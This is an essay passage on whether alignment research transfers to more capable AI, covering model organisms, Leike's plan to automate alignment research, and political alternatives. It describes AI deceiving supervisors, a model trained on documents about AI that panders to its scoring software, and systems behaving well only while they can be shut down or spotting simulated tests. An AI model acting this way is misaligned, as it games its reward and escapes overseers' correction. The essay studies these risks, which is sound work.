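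Commenters on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* disagreed about whether the gap between successive models is growing. One side argued that it is, because progress is smooth but exponential. Someone asked in reply what units this assumed, since the gap didn't seem to be widening when measured by how often people prefer a new model's answers to the previous one's. Neither measure directly shows how much of what researchers learn about alignment from one model still holds for the next.

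Some experiments do test transfer on a small scale. Researchers build *model organisms*, AI systems they deliberately misalign in a known way, to check whether a method finds or fixes the fault. In 2022, Karnofsky compared alignment research to studying human medicine using only mice, because it wasn't clear that anyone could train a system to deceive its supervisors even on purpose, an obstacle that has since become much smaller.

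Hubinger describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on invented documents about a type of AI system that panders to the software scoring its answers. They then trained the model to show some of the traits in the documents, and it picked up the others. He hopes developers could use the same method with good traits, training the ones that are easy to check and getting the rest without training them directly. This would be a high transfer fraction within a single model. The researchers could check every trait in the experiment, but with a system that people can't reliably evaluate, they wouldn't know whether it had also picked up the untrained traits.

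Karnofsky gives another reason why a good result might not carry over. A system that behaves well while people can shut it down may behave differently once they can't, like King Lear's daughters after he gave up his throne. Nobody can safely test this for real. Researchers can simulate it, but a capable system might recognise the simulation. For the most lethal problems, then, f is unknown partly because the real test is too dangerous to run, which is also why feedback is poor.

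### What other work would do better

People who agree that the hardest part of alignment remains unsolved still disagree about what should replace or supplement current research. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares complained that almost nobody was focusing on the technical challenges that seemed most central to him. His complaint supports premise 4 only if having more people work on those challenges would lead to progress.

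In January 2026, Leike wrote that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they could read and understand what their models produced, and that aligning systems whose actions people don't understand was still unsolved. But he thinks researchers have an easier route than solving that problem themselves. They need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well. They could still check that model's work, and it could then try to align superintelligence. On this plan, work on current models leads directly to the tool for the hard problem, so the transfer fraction could be high.

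Leike also reports little progress on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, where answers can't be clearly marked right or wrong, although his team's supervision research focused on them for much of 2025. Alignment research is one of these tasks. He hopes to get around the difficulty by starting with areas where researchers can already measure progress, such as stopping a misaligned model from doing damage, and by writing scoring rules for other areas. Premise 1 would then be true of automated researchers too, since they would begin with whatever is easiest to score.

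A reader replying to Leike raised a different problem. Human scientists correct many of their errors because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. Thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, with no independent group to catch them.

Hubinger supports the plan to automate alignment research but thinks people still need to work on the hard problems now. Automation will probably be gradual and still need a lot of human help. Making the automated researcher trustworthy may require solving some of the hard problems first. If people haven't worked on those problems, they won't know what to ask the automated researcher for or how well it is doing, and there may be too little time to leave everything to the end.

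He recommends work meant to create feedback on lethal problems, whereas the critics describe a choice between quick experiments and work without feedback. He wants more interpretability research, partly because it could show what a system is thinking when its behaviour is no longer a reliable guide. He also wants model organisms for the dangers of long-term tasks, so that researchers can study those dangers before they appear in products. If these projects succeed, premise 2 will become less true, and the choice between tractable and lethal problems will matter less.

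Others doubt that the hard problems will be as hard as Hubinger fears. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job in December 2025, argued in a reply to Hubinger that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, because no new model will suddenly be able to take over. He thought Anthropic's researchers should continue and nearly everyone else should do something else. So he accepts a version of premise 4, but for the opposite reason, which is that current research is working well enough not to need more people. Hubinger agreed that the present level of investment was working, but expected the problem to become much harder.

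According to Transformer's 2026 news article *No, alignment isn't solved*, David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that some methods for supervising more capable systems had worked better than he expected. He still thinks many things will stop working once models far exceed human ability.

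For some of these people, the best alternative is political action rather than technical research. Greenblatt thinks political will for international coordination, together with much more investment in safety, could lower the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI to 7%. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. In April 2026, Yudkowsky published an essay called *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

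Premise 4 must also hold when these options are considered. If laws would reduce the risk more than any research, then moving researchers from tractable problems to lethal ones would not be the best response, even if the first three premises were true. But political work has tractability problems too. Christiano noted in 2022 that getting everyone to refrain from building powerful AI would take a kind of international coordination that has often failed, even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to defect was much smaller.
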